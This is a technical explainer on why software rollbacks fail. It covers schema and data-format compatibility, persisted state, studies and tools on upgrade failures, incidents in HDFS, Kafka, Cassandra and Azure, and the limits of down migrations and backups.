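# Why software rollbacks fail: schema migrations, persisted state and roll-forward fixes

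## What a rollback restores and what it leaves behind

A rollback returns a running system to an earlier version of its code or configuration. When a new release turns out to be faulty, operators put the previous version back and look for the fault once users are no longer exposed to it. The alternative is a roll-forward, in which they repair the fault and deploy a corrected version. Rolling back is usually quicker, because the previous version already exists and has already run in production. But it leaves in place whatever the faulty release wrote to a database, file or cache, and the previous version has to work with that data.

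Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives a small example. A team changes a service so that it compresses data before saving it to disk and decompresses it when reading it back. Later, the team wants to return to the earlier version for some other reason. That version has no decompression step, so it cannot read the compressed records, and rolling back became impossible once the first of them was saved. Pokkunuri assumes that both versions work as intended and looks only at the change from one to the other. AWS has found that changes like this one, to the format in which programs save or exchange data, are the most common reason it cannot roll back.

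### How code gets replaced

A deployment moves a software environment from one version to another. When a program runs as one process on one machine, the old process stops before the new one starts, so the two versions never run together. Large services run on many servers, and stopping them all at once would take the service down. Operators instead use a rolling update, replacing a few servers at a time while the rest keep answering requests. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that runs software across many machines. According to *Deployments*, part of its manual, the default settings keep at least 75 percent of the desired copies running and never allow more than 125 percent. With four desired copies, between three and five run at any moment during an update, some old and some new.

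In a canary deployment, operators first give the new version to a small share of servers or users, leave the rest (the control) on the old one, and compare the two. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails 20 percent of requests. With a canary that receives 5 percent of traffic, the overall error rate is only 1 percent. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the deployment should pause and roll back.

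Software can decide to roll back without a person. CodeDeploy, Amazon's deployment service, can do so when a deployment fails or a measurement crosses a threshold the operator has set, according to AWS's *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy*. IMVU pioneered a variant that monitors business metrics and rolls back when they show a statistically significant drop, according to *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website.

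Blue-green deployment avoids the gradual changeover. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), on the same website, describes two production environments kept as nearly identical as possible. Blue serves users while the new release goes through final testing on green. A router then switches all traffic to green, and blue stays idle but ready. Operators roll back by pointing the router at blue again.

These methods differ in speed and in how many users a bad release reaches, but they all depend on code being replaceable. The old version is a finished package in storage that any number of servers can run. It behaves the same on a server that starts it today as on one that started it last week, and nothing needs to be saved from a server that is shut down. Under these conditions, a rollback is nearly a complete remedy. According to the Kubernetes manual, Deployments usually run programs that keep no state.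 Rolling one back restores only the Pod template, which describes what software to run and how to label it. CodeDeploy's rollbacks are technically new deployments, with new identification numbers, that install an older revision. In both systems, the old code runs in the environment as it is now.

Each method offers less protection once the program writes to a shared resource. Google's 1 percent figure holds only if the canary's faults affect only the canary's own requests. If canary servers save compressed records to a store that every server reads, the servers handling the other 95 percent of the traffic can read those records too. When the old servers fail on them, the failures count toward the control's error rate and make the canary look healthier than the control. Google warns that a bad canary can harm the control when the two share something that can fail.

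In blue-green deployment, the rollback problem depends on whether the two environments share a database. If each has its own, blue lacks the transactions that users made while green was live. The 2010 article suggests sending transactions to both environments, where the design permits, or running the new release in read-only mode for a while before it accepts changes. If the environments share a database, no transactions are lost, but blue must handle everything green wrote. According to the software architecture project arc42, switching back in that arrangement restores traffic in seconds, but restores correctness only as long as the data changes stayed compatible.

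### The state a release can touch

Persisted state is anything a program writes that outlives the running process. Databases are the obvious case, but the AWS engineer Marc Brooker, in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, also warns about caches and what the post calls softer and more implicit state (queued requests, work in progress and running workflows). In the conference talk *Escaping Version Skew*, the OpenAI engineer Ostrow (2026) adds mobile apps and other outside clients, which update on a schedule the operator does not control. These kinds of state differ most in how long they last.

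| Kind of state | What a new release may leave there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Database rows and documents | Records in a new format, converted values | Until someone rewrites or deletes them |
| Files and stored objects | Data in a new encoding, such as compressed data | Until someone rewrites or deletes them |
| Caches | Ready-made results in a new format | Until they expire or someone clears them |
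| Queues and event logs | Messages for other programs | Until a reader takes them or, in a log, until the retention period ends |
| Requests and workflows in progress | Half-finished work | Until the work ends, which for some workflows takes days |
| Checkpoints, metadata and configuration snapshots | Saved positions and settings from which servers restart | Until a newer copy replaces them |
| Backups and analytical copies | Exports of the data in its latest form | Often for years |

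Even short-lived data, such as messages in a queue, can cause errors. The speaker notes for Ostrow's talk, included with the code for Ostrow's compatibility checker, jsoncompat, give the example of a new eye-color field that the receiving program requires. If the receiver changes first, it rejects messages from senders that have not changed yet. Even if both changed at the same instant, messages already in transit would fail. The errors end only when both sides have been on the same version long enough for the queues to empty, whereas database rows do not clear on their own.

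### The compatibility condition

Backward compatibility means that newer code can read data that older code wrote, and forward compatibility means that older code can read data that newer code wrote. These definitions come from "Encoding and Evolution", a chapter in the second edition of *Designing Data-Intensive Applications* (Kleppmann and Riccomini, 2026). Backward compatibility is easier to achieve because the programmers of the new version can look up the old format and handle it. The programmers of the old version could not know the new format, so the most they could do was make their code skip data it did not recognize.

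A rollback needs forward compatibility, but the terminology can be misleading. AWS calls a version "backwards compatible" when operators can roll it back without errors, and AWS's *Ensure backwards compatibility for data store and schema changes* applies the phrase to changes after which previous versions keep working. Under the textbook definitions, that is forward compatibility. A team that takes the phrase in the textbook sense and tests accordingly will test its upgrade but not its rollback.

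Let W(v) be the set of formats that version v writes, and R(v) the set of formats that it reads correctly. The notation A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B.

- Upgrading needs W(old) ⊆ R(new).
- Rolling back needs W(new) ⊆ R(old).
- A rolling update needs both at once, because old and new servers read each other's data while it lasts.

In the compression example, the old version writes and reads only plain data. The new version writes compressed data and, if its programmers were careful, reads both kinds, so the upgrade condition holds. The rollback condition fails because compressed data is in W(new) but not in R(old). A rolling update also fails, even if no one attempts a rollback. AWS notes that if the data is in a shared store, servers still on the old version will fail to read it during the deployment. Microsoft accordingly tells users of its Azure Service Fabric platform that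 code and data format must be compatible in both directions during a rolling upgrade.

A rolling update on shared data exposes some incompatibilities early, while most servers still run the old version. In an all-at-once switch, such as blue-green deployment, the old code doesn't read data written by the new version until a rollback.

Ostrow states the same test using one set per version, L(schema), which contains every value allowed by a schema, the formal description of a data format. A new writer is safe for an old reader when L(new) ⊆ L(old), and an old writer is safe for a new reader when L(old) ⊆ L(new). If both must hold, the two sets are equal, so a program that writes exactly what it accepts cannot change its format during a rolling update. The format can change only when a version reads more than it writes. Ostrow therefore recommends separate definitions, a strict one for writing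 today's format and a wider one for reading that also accepts the formats of the last few writers. Amazon's two-phase deployment also relies on versions reading more than they write, because it updates every server to read a new format before any server writes it.

The idea predates current tools. In *Extending and Versioning Languages*, a draft for the web standards body W3C, Orchard (2007) distinguished the texts that a data language defines from the larger set that it accepts. For example, a format for people's names might define a given name and a family name, and require programs that read it to ignore anything else. If a later version adds a middle name, older programs still accept the data because they ignore the extra field.

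Confluent, which sells software built around the messaging system Kafka, gives the example of a user record with a name and a favorite number. Adding a favorite color with "green" as the default is safe because old readers ignore the extra field and new readers fill in "green" when an old record lacks it. Removing the favorite number breaks old readers, which expect a value and have no default. A rollback is therefore often safe after a field is added, but not after the removal of a field for which the old readers have no default.

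The condition as written compares two versions, but a database usually holds data written by more than two. O'Reilly points out that some values in a database may be five milliseconds old and others five years old, and the old ones stay in their original encoding unless someone has rewritten them. A version t can therefore safely take over only if W(u) ⊆ R(t) for every version u whose data remains, however long ago u went out of service. This applies to upgrades, so programmers cannot delete the code that reads an old format until a backfill has converted the last old record. It also applies to rollbacks, where the remaining data includes whatever the withdrawn release wrote.

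Checks between neighboring versions can miss this. Suppose version 1 writes format A, version 2 reads A and B and writes B, and version 3 reads B and C and writes C. Each new version passes a check against the one before it, but version 3 cannot read a record last written by version 1. Confluent's Schema Registry, which checks each new schema before programs can use it, calls a check against all earlier versions "transitive". Its default check is not transitive and tests only whether new readers can handle old data, so it gives no assurance for rollbacks. Confluent says the default is meant to let a program reread a message log from the beginning, but a log that holds messages from three schemas needs the transitive setting for that. Stricter settings exist, but Confluent describes forward compatibility as harder to work with because programmers must anticipate future changes.

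### Readable and still wrong

The condition covers only whether a version can read the data, and an earlier version can read a value that is wrong. Suppose a faulty release saves every discounted price as zero. The format is unchanged, so both halves of the condition hold. Rolling back stops the release from writing more zeros, but the existing ones stay in the database, and the restored version will charge customers nothing for those items. Brooker makes the general point that rolling back does not repair state that a release has corrupted, lost or leaked, and that repairing it may be impossible.

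The meaning of data can also change while its format stays the same. Orchard observed that the same text could carry different and incompatible information in two versions of a language. If a new version stores amounts in cents where the old one stored dollars, the old code will read 1999 as $1,999 instead of $19.99, without raising an error. Strictly speaking, this breaks the condition, because R(v) contains only what a version reads correctly. A program that compares schemas will not detect the change, because both schemas describe a whole number. Ostrow advises writing every rule that the program's logic depends on into the schema, but according to the notes to the talk, a checker can analyze only the rules it finds there.

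Two versions can be incompatible even when neither the format nor the stored data has changed. In another of AWS's examples, pairs of servers send each other a heartbeat, a brief signal that they are still running, every five seconds. A release lengthens the interval to ten. Servers on the old version then go more than five seconds without a heartbeat, treat their partners as failed and close the connections. This one-number change makes both the rollout and the rollback unsafe while the fleet runs both versions.

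The condition also does not cover what the old code does after reading. An old version may load a record, ignore a field it does not recognize, update something else and save the record without that field. O'Reilly says programmers can avoid this loss by taking care to preserve unknown fields. If they have not done so, the restored version gradually erases data the newer one added, leaving gaps when the corrected release is later deployed.

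A rollback can leave data behind without causing read errors. If the blue and green environments have separate databases, the old version can read every record in blue's database after the switch back, but the orders customers placed while green was live are missing.

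## Old code reading data written by new code

After a rollback, the old code may have to read data that the new version saved. It may crash at startup, reject a record, accept a record but misread a value, or read a record correctly but damage it on the next save. Most documented cases come from upgrades, in which new code reads old data, but the same kinds of change can break a rollback.

### What 123 upgrade failures had in common

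The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study of 123 failures in eight open-source systems that run across many machines. Two thirds came from the database Cassandra (44) and the Hadoop Distributed File System, or HDFS (38). The rest came from the database HBase, the messaging system Kafka, the cluster tools MapReduce, YARN and Mesos, and the coordination service ZooKeeper.

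The researchers counted only failures that required an upgrade, excluding bugs that would also appear on a fresh installation of the new version. They searched the projects' public issue trackers for resolved, valid reports with the word "upgrade" in the title or, for reports after 2018, anywhere in the text. They then repeatedly drew one report at random from each system, discarding those that did not fit, and four of the systems ran out of reports. The sample shows what the reported failures look like, but not how often upgrades fail.

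These failures were unusually severe. Outside Cassandra, which uses different priority labels, developers gave 38 percent of them the highest priority, "Blocker", compared with 10 percent of other bugs. They affected all or most users in 67 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for failures in general, though the latter figure comes from an earlier study of a partly different set of systems. In 34 cases the whole cluster went down, and in 20 the system lost or corrupted data. Of the 112 reports that named a version, 70 (63 percent) were filed after the new version's release, so testing had missed those bugs.

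In 77 of the 123 cases (63 percent), two versions made incompatible assumptions about the same data. In most of the others, the upgrade procedure conflicted with normal work. For example, an HDFS client waits 30 seconds for a restarting server, but an upgrade usually takes longer, so the client marks a healthy server as bad.

Of the 77 incompatibilities, 60 percent involved stored data and 40 percent involved network messages. Only the stored data remains once a rollback has returned every server to the old version. Zhang and colleagues also distinguished syntax incompatibilities, where one version could not parse the other's data, from semantic ones, where it parsed the data but handled it wrongly.

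| Kind of incompatibility | What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No parser for the other version's format | 17 |
| Syntax | A parser existed but had a bug | 24 |
| Syntax | Format defined through a serialization library changed | 7 |
| Syntax | Numbering of a list of options changed | 2 |
| Semantics | Incomplete version checks | 16 |
| Semantics | Library read the data correctly, program misinterpreted it | 6 |
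| Semantics | Other | 5 |

A serialization library uses a written definition of a format to generate the code that converts data in memory to bytes and back. Programmers wrote that code themselves for the formats in the first two rows.

### Data that the reader cannot parse

In the simplest failure, the old code has no parser for the new data. Cassandra's servers keep each other informed through short messages called gossip, and one release changed the type of identifier in those messages (issue CASSANDRA-4195). During a rolling update, servers still on the old version received the new messages and tried to update their copy of the database schema, but got stuck because they could not parse its identifier. The whole cluster stopped working. The same failure would also occur in a rolling rollback for as long as both versions were running.

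HDFS had a similar problem. Apache Hadoop's *StorageType is incompatible when rolling upgrade to 2.6/2.6+ versions* describes an update from version 2.5.0 to 2.6.0, which introduced new storage types (labels for the hardware that holds a piece of data). The update produced errors on servers that stored files. The Hadoop code that translates these labels handles each type it knows and raises an error for any other. Stopping at an unknown value is defensible in a program that must not misplace data, but one new label can then halt an old server.

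An incomplete parser can cause data loss. A later HDFS release could load file-system images that predated inodes (records that describe individual files), but it skipped a step that filled in the table of inodes. The files were all in memory, but when the server next saved an image in its own format, it left out every inode. The next attempt to load that image failed, and all the files were lost. An operator who checked the system right after the upgrade could have missed the fault, because the first read had apparently succeeded.

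Programs often save an option from an enum, a fixed list of named options, as its position number in the list. In HDFS-15624, developers added NVDIMM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, to the middle of an enum of storage types, which moved every later entry up by one. HDFS saved quotas, the limits on the use of each storage type, under these numbers, so existing quotas could become invalid after an upgrade, according to Apache Hadoop's *Fix the SetQuotaByStorageTypeOp problem after updating hadoop*.

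Suppose the list runs memory (0), SSD (1), disk (2) and archive (3), and the new version inserts a type at position 1. The new version will read an old disk quota, saved as 2, as an SSD quota. It saves its own disk quotas as 3, so after a rollback the old version applies them to archive storage. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a syntax failure, but parsing can succeed because 3 is a valid number in both versions.

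The mistake is easy to make because the code that depends on the order can be far from the list. When colleagues discussed whether the change was compatible, the Hadoop developer Mingliang Liu replied that he had seen no code that relied on the numbering, and pointed to a code comment saying that the list was sorted by speed. Programmers can avoid the problem by leaving placeholder entries in the list for later additions, as some of the projects do, or by saving names instead of numbers.

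Protocol Buffers, Google's serialization library, lets programmers mark a field as required, and a reader rejects any record without it. In HDFS-14726, developers added a required transaction number, and upgraded servers raised errors on data from servers that had not yet been upgraded. HBase developers made the same mistake between versions 2.2.0 and 2.3.3 with a required timestamp, and the upgraded master server crashed at startup. The usual remedy is to make every new field optional.

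A rollback usually works after the new version adds a field but not after it removes a required one, such as the favorite number in Confluent's example. It also fails if the new version makes a required field optional and sometimes leaves it empty. A team can therefore upgrade without errors and discover the problem only when it tries to roll back.

### Version labels and changed meanings

A common defense is to store a version number with the data, so that the program reading it can choose the right parser or reject an unrecognized format. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for anything a program writes to disk or sends over the network. However, incomplete version checks caused 16 of the 27 semantic failures.

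HDFS-1936 describes a failure caused by a misleading version number. HDFS marks each saved image of its directory with a layout version, and code used that number to decide which features to expect. Developers raised the number for release 0.20 from 19 to 31. Any image with a number above 24 was supposed to be compressed, but release 0.20 did not compress its images. A later release read the 31, tried to decompress the data, and failed. The developers proposed listing the features that each version supports, so that code would no longer infer them by comparing version numbers.

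Version numbers are also ambiguous when two changes share one. The fix for the quota bug gave the change in storage types its own layout version, −66. (HDFS layout versions are negative and count downward; the 19 and 31 above leave out the minus sign.) But a separate fix, which recorded modification times for snapshots, had taken the same number, as Apache Hadoop's *Rework HDFS-15624 Fix the SetQuotaByStorageTypeOp problem after updating hadoop* reports. As a result, −66 no longer identified which of the two changes a file contained. Kafka's developers once made the opposite mistake and changed a format without changing its number.

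Version labels can also be wrong because programmers are trying to keep a rollback possible. Koneru's *NN restart fails after RollingUpgrade from 2.x to 3.x* describes such a failure in the NameNode, the HDFS server that keeps the directory of files. After the upgrade, and until an operator finalized it, the NameNode marked its log of changes with the old layout version so that a downgrade would still work, but it wrote the entries in the new layout. If it restarted during that period, it failed when reading its own log. Version 2.x would presumably have had the same problem with those entries.

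In KAFKA-7403, the meaning of the format changed without any change to the format itself. Programs that read messages from Kafka, called consumers, save their position in the message log as an offset so that they can resume after a restart. Kafka deletes saved offsets after a while, and version 2.1.0 changed the rules for deleting them. Previously, according to Apache Kafka's *KIP-211 Revise Expiration Semantics of Consumer Group Offsets*, an offset expired at a fixed time, which the server usually calculated by adding a retention period to the time it was saved.

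A client on version 0.11 sent a server on 2.1.0 a request to save an offset with the default retention time. The server parsed the request correctly, but under the new rules a default retention time meant that no expiry time was needed, so the server left that field empty. Code that followed the older rules then tried to use the empty field, and the system failed.

In a related bug, Kafka deleted data without crashing. *KAFKA-8069* describes servers that ran version 2.1 but still used an older protocol to talk to each other. Operators keep the older protocol during an upgrade so that they can roll back. When such a server reloaded its saved offsets, for instance after a restart, it deleted them much earlier than it should have. Consumers lost their places, and reinstalling the old version would not have recovered the offsets.

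### Fields that an old writer drops

An old version that reads new data correctly can still damage it by saving a record without the fields it does not know. The program raises no error, and the saved record is valid by the old version's rules.

A Microsoft outage shows the effect in production, although Microsoft had not rolled back any software. On 9 October 2025 a fault in Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to Microsoft's and its customers' servers, made the Azure Portal hard to reach. The portal is the website where customers manage their cloud services. According to the timeline in Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), engineers acted at 11:59 UTC to route the portal's traffic around Front Door.

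The scripts for this used an older version of a programming interface. According to Redmond Magazine's *Back-to-Back Azure Portal Outages Expose Front Door Weaknesses* (2025), a column that draws on Microsoft's incident report, that version lacked one configuration value, so the scripts' calls deleted it. The column does not name the value. Nothing seemed wrong for more than seven hours, while the portal's traffic bypassed Front Door.

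At 19:39, after the first outage had ended, engineers began moving the traffic back. Four minutes later the management portals started to fail. Because the value was missing, Front Door's endpoints falsely reported themselves as unhealthy and stopped routing traffic. The Azure Portal was available again at 21:30, but Microsoft confirmed only at 23:59 that the other portals had recovered. Customers' own services kept running, and customers could still manage them through programs, according to the Microsoft notice on Missouri S&T's university status page, *Azure services degraded* (2025).

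Moving the traffic back was in effect a configuration rollback. The old route was available again after the first outage, but it failed because a setting it depended on had disappeared in the meantime, and restoring the route did not restore the setting. Redmond Magazine concludes that regular failover tests could have prevented the second outage.

After a rollback, every restored server may drop fields it doesn't recognize when it rewrites a record. The damage spreads only as users edit their records. The old version can prevent it by preserving unknown fields or by sending only the fields that change, but it must already do one or the other before the rollback.

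### Finding incompatibilities before release

Most of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied would have been easy to reproduce. None needed more than three servers, close to 90 percent did not depend on timing, and more than 80 percent appeared between consecutive major or minor versions. Half needed only the system's own stress tests with default settings. Developers lacked a way to run those tests across two versions, since standard testing tools run one version at a time.

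Zhang and colleagues therefore built DUPTester, which simulates a three-server cluster on one machine. It tests three situations:

- All servers stop, and the new version starts on the data that the old one left.
- Servers change version one by one while the cluster is working.
- Servers with the new version join a cluster that runs the old one.

DUPTester uses the developers' existing stress tests and unit tests as its workload and looks for crashes, exceptions and error messages. It found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures in Cassandra, HBase, Kafka and the data warehouse Hive, 14 of which crashed the upgraded server, and raised four false alarms. But it reproduced only five of 15 failures chosen at random from the researchers' own study, partly because the existing tests did not create the data that triggered the others.

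Their second tool, DUPChecker, compares the definitions that two versions give to a serialization library, without running either version. It reports changes that break compatibility, such as renumbered fields and added or removed required fields. It found 878 such changes in seven systems. The researchers classed 700 as errors, which are certain to cause a failure if one version reads the affected data from the other. The developers of HBase and Impala, a database query engine, confirmed all the reports about their systems, and HBase's developers asked to add DUPChecker to their own tools.

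The total of 700 errors is less impressive than it looks, because Hive and Impala account for 602 of them and it is unknown how many of the affected formats two versions ever exchange in practice. DUPChecker's separate check for enums found two bugs. But library definitions and enums together caused only nine of the 77 incompatibilities in the study. Most came from formats with custom parsers, which have no definitions for DUPChecker to compare.

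Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, address failures that existing tests miss. They call these data format incompatibility bugs and count Google Cloud's June 2025 outage among them. Their tool generates tests by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and varying the ones that produce something new. This is difficult for upgrades because fuzzing depends on speed. Even with almost no data, an upgrade took 5 seconds in MongoDB, 31 in Cassandra, 90 in HBase and 145 in HDFS, because servers have to save their data, shut down, restart, check their disks and rejoin the cluster. A database could process millions of ordinary operations in the same time.

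UpFuzz therefore has to choose which stored states to test with an upgrade. A Cassandra bug in the upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0 shows why that is difficult. A query for one row returned two, but only if the row ended exactly at the boundary of an index block and a user had deleted the table's last column. Fuzzers usually look for inputs that make a program run lines of code it has not run before. Here the old version ran the same code whether or not the two conditions held, so code coverage alone would not have led an ordinary fuzzer to keep the input.

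UpFuzz looks at the data instead and chooses its tests in four steps:

1. It traces the program's code backward from each write to disk, to find which data in memory ends up there, directly or through copies.
2. It inserts a monitor between the point where the program last changes that data and the point where it saves it.
3. The monitors look for properties that no earlier test has produced, such as a value at the end of a block, an empty list, or two fields that are equal. They also look for rare combinations of these in one object, like the pair in the Cassandra bug.
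4. UpFuzz gives priority to properties close to a data structure whose definition differs between the two versions, since that is where the new code has to convert something.

UpFuzz always runs an upgrade for a test that shows something new. Among the other tests, it skips the upgrade for 40 percent of the purely random ones and a smaller share of those it reached through many rounds of variation. After each upgrade, it looks for crashes and errors, sends the same queries to both versions and compares the answers. DUPTester doesn't compare answers, so it cannot detect a wrong answer that comes without an error.

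UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown bugs of this kind in Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crashed the cluster, four lost or corrupted data, and five caused errors or wrong results when reading. In one, deleted rows came back after the upgrade. In another, HBase could not replay its log of recent changes because the new version had added a required field, a mistake its developers had made before. Developers have confirmed eight of the bugs and fixed three of those. UpFuzz found seven of the 15 only when it analyzed data formats, and DUPTester could not trigger most of the 15.

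### The untested direction

UpFuzz stops a small cluster running the old version, starts the new version on its data and looks for faults. This tests whether new code can read old data, but a rollback needs old code to read new data. DUPTester does the same as UpFuzz in the first of its three situations. In the other two, old and new servers exchange messages, so old code reads new data, but no old server ever starts on files that a new one has written. Many of the results still apply to rollbacks because a renumbered list or field is misread in both directions, but nobody can infer from the counts how often a rollback fails on stored data.

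The way Zhang and colleagues collected their cases probably also led them to undercount rollbacks that worked and some that failed. They searched for the word "upgrade", so they would have missed a report that mentioned only a downgrade. They also note that users may not report a failure that they fixed by going back to the old version.

Two bugs show that the gap matters. DUPTester found the first, CASSANDRA-15794. Cassandra 4.0 did not support an older form of table and would not start if it found one. Before stopping, it had already written new commit logs, the files from which Cassandra recovers recent changes. Version 3.11.4 did not recognize these logs and crashed, so the operator could run neither version, even though 4.0 had not served any users. The second, HDFS-14831, is an older bug that Han and colleagues used to check DUPTester. Any downgrade triggers it, whatever data the cluster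 holds. DUPTester reproduced it, which suggests that existing tools could test rollbacks if someone ran them with the versions in reverse order.

In the absence of a study of this problem, the best evidence is what projects tell their users. According to the Kafka 2.1 notes, as quoted by a user planning an upgrade, the release changes the format for saved offsets and cannot be downgraded once the upgrade is complete. In HDFS, a downgrade restores the old software and keeps the current data, while a rollback also returns the data to its state before the upgrade. According to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS-5754*, a rolling upgrade that changes the layout version can be undone only by a rollback. That rollback discards everything users have written since the upgrade.

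Apache Kafka's *KIP-915 Txn and Group Coordinator Downgrade Foundation* covers downgrades of the coordinators, the parts of a Kafka server that keep track of consumers and transactions. Coordinators store their state as records in Kafka's own logs and read it back when they start. An older coordinator failed if it read a record type it did not know, or a known type with a higher version number. Adding a single field to a record could therefore make a downgrade extremely difficult.

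The developers considered having the new version convert its records back to the old format before it shut down. They rejected this, mainly because some records belong to transactions still in progress, which Kafka could not abort from the server. Instead they changed the old versions so that coordinators would skip unknown record types and accept a more flexible format, in which readers ignore optional fields they do not recognize. Coordinators would still write the previous format, so that installing the change did not itself prevent a downgrade.

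The developers planned to add this to the existing release lines, from 3.0 to 3.4, through a maintenance release for each. Once a later version introduces a new optional field, operators can go back to one of these maintenance releases but no further. Anyone on an older release has to upgrade twice, first to a version that tolerates the new records and then to one that writes them. An old coordinator skips records whose type it does not know and cannot delete them, so they stay in the log until the next upgrade. The developers accepted this because they expect downgrades to be temporary.

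An old version can safely ignore a new field only if it can do without it. If the field controls who may access something, an old coordinator that ignores it will keep running and grant access it should refuse. For such changes, Apache Kafka proposes raising the record's version number and marking the release as incompatible, so that operators have to force a downgrade.

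## Schema migrations that cannot be reversed

Kafka's developers considered converting new records back to the old format before a downgrade, but decided against it. Many database migration tools support this kind of reversal. A schema migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column, and often converts the existing data. Developers write each migration as an "up" script, and the tool runs these scripts in order. Developers can also write a "down" script that reverses the migration. If the down script fully restored the earlier database, operators could run it and redeploy the old code, which could then read all the data.

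### What a down script restores

*Active Record Migrations*, in the manual for the popular web framework Ruby on Rails, describes the usual arrangement. Rails keeps a database table that lists the migrations it has already run. One command runs the up part of every migration missing from the list, and another reverses the latest migration by running its down part. For simple changes, Rails works out the down part itself, such as dropping a table that the up part created.

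Redgate's *Undo migrations*, from the manual for the migration tool Flyway, gives a sample migration and the script that undoes it. The migration creates a table of cars, adds a column for driver's license numbers to the table of owners, and adds DeLorean to a list of brands. The undo script deletes DeLorean from the list, drops the license column and drops the car table. This restores the old structure but deletes any cars and license numbers that users entered in the meantime. If DeLorean was already on the list before the migration, the script deletes that older entry too. When writing the script, the developer knew the old structure but not what data the tables would contain when someone ran it.

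A sample migration in the Rails manual has the same problem. Its up script sets the price of every product to "free", and its down script changes each "free" price to the literal text "original_price". The sample is there to show the syntax, but no down script could restore the old prices, because the database no longer holds them.

### When an undo is possible

Let f be the conversion that turns an old row into a new one. Let S be the old rows that nobody has changed since the migration, and N the rows that users have added or changed since. An undo is a function g from new rows back to old ones. It loses nothing if g(f(x)) = x for every x in S, and if f(g(y)) = y for every y in N, so that migrating forward again would bring back what users entered. Such a g exists exactly when two conditions hold:

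1. No two different rows in S become the same new row.
2. Every row y in N has an old-format equivalent, meaning some possible old row x with f(x) = y.

Both conditions are necessary. If two different old rows a and b both become c, g(c) cannot equal both, so g is wrong for at least one of them. If no old row converts to y, converting g(y) forward cannot give y. Together the conditions are sufficient, because g can return the one old row that each new row from S came from and, for any other row in N, any old row that converts to that row.

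A "row" here means the values that the script converts, without the row's identifier. Including identifiers would make every row unique, but a down script could use them to restore the old values only if someone had kept a list matching each identifier to its old value, which would be a copy of the old data.

Suppose a service has 1,000 customer accounts, and a status column gives each account one of five values. A new version needs to know only whether a customer may log in, so the migration replaces the status column with a yes/no column. The best possible down script changes every "yes" to the most common status among customers who could log in, and every "no" to the most common status among those who could not.

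| Old status | Accounts | After the migration | After the down script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 600 | Yes | Active |
| Trial | 150 | Yes | Active (wrong) |
| Paused | 120 | No | Paused |
| Banned | 50 | No | Paused (wrong) |
| Closed | 80 | No | Paused (wrong) |

The script restores 720 accounts correctly and 280 wrongly. The service might now bill 150 trial customers and let 50 banned ones resume their accounts.

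Suppose the team kept a copy of the status column, and the new version ran for a day before the rollback. During that day, staff locked 30 existing accounts and 60 customers signed up. The copy gives the right status for the 970 accounts that nobody touched, but it is out of date for the 30 locked accounts, and restoring it would let those customers back in. Of the new accounts, 45 have "yes", 10 have "no", and five are blank because the new version leaves the column empty until a customer confirms an email address. None of the five old statuses means "unconfirmed", so the blank rows fail the second condition. The other 85 new or locked accounts pass it, because at least one old status fits each of them. But more than one fits, and nobody recorded which one is right. Someone has to choose a status for all 90 accounts by hand or by guesswork.

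Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* distinguishes the same two problems. An automatic script that reverses structural changes cannot restore data that the migration deleted. Preserving data that users have entered since the migration is a separate task, which matters little in development but a great deal in production.

The first condition also depends on which rows are in the database. If a test database contains only active and paused accounts, the migration above is reversible there, so a test of the down script would pass even though the same script would damage the production data.

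### Dropped columns and changed types

Dropping a column is the extreme case of the first condition, since every value in it is lost. pg-flux, a small open-source migration tool, generates down scripts automatically but leaves them empty for dropped tables and columns, emptied tables and type changes. Rails lets developers write a down method that only raises an error, so that nobody reverses the migration by mistake. Sourcegraph, which makes code search software, says in its rollback instructions that losing the column's data may be acceptable if the column allowed empty values and the previous version tolerates them. Otherwise someone has to fill the column with a default value, and in some cases even that would break assumptions in the code.

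Adding a column loses no existing data, but reversing the change drops the column and deletes whatever users have put there. Running the up script again restores only an empty column. For this reason, according to Atlas (2024), which makes a competing migration tool, teams that temporarily redeploy a previous version usually leave the database as it is. Old code can often work with an extra column, and stepwise schema changes rely on this.

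A change of column type can fail either condition. Converting prices from decimals to whole numbers turns both 19.99 and 19.49 into 19, so it fails the first condition immediately. A conversion that loses no data can still fail later. One sample in the Rails manual converts a price column from whole numbers to text and back. Each number has its own text form, so the down script works right after the migration, but once the new version saves a price as "on request", there is no number to convert it to.

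Some upgrades change data through a script separate from the schema migration. Prisma, whose library connects programs to databases, warned users of an earlier version that a down migration reverts the schema but not these data changes.

### Migrations that stop halfway

A down script is written to reverse an up script that finished. Redgate points out that a migration of ten statements can fail at any one of them, while the down script reverses all ten. In an example from Atlas, an up script should add two columns but stops after one. The down script then fails too, because it tries to remove a column that does not exist, and the database matches neither the old version nor the new one.

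Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. PostgreSQL allows most structural changes inside a transaction, so if a migration fails, the database undoes all its changes. MySQL does not, so the statements that ran before the failure stay in effect. Rails puts each migration in a transaction wherever the database supports it, but the tool golang-migrate does not do so automatically, according to Atlas (2025). PostgreSQL's command for building an index without blocking other work is one of the exceptions. It cannot run in a transaction, so GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* tells developers to run it outside one.

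SQLServerCentral's *Dealing with Failed SQL Migrations in MariaDB or MySQL* reports that rebuilding a production database after a failed migration has taken up to 24 hours, and that restoring a backup could also take hours. It recommends writing rollback scripts that work from whatever point the migration reached.

### Restoring a backup

Restoring a backup does not depend on either condition, because operators do not have to reconstruct the old rows from the new ones. Redgate says that undo scripts do not replace backups, and that no migration script can break a restore procedure once a team has tested it.

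Restoring a backup loses every write made since the backup was taken. In the example, a backup from just before the migration restores all 1,000 statuses exactly but loses the 60 new accounts and the 30 locks. It also loses that day's writes to tables the migration never touched. Operators can try to copy the newer rows from the live database, but those rows are in the new format, so the second condition applies again. A restore loses nothing only if nobody has written to the database since the backup. Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* therefore describes rolling back a production database as acceptable if it has not yet left its maintenance window.

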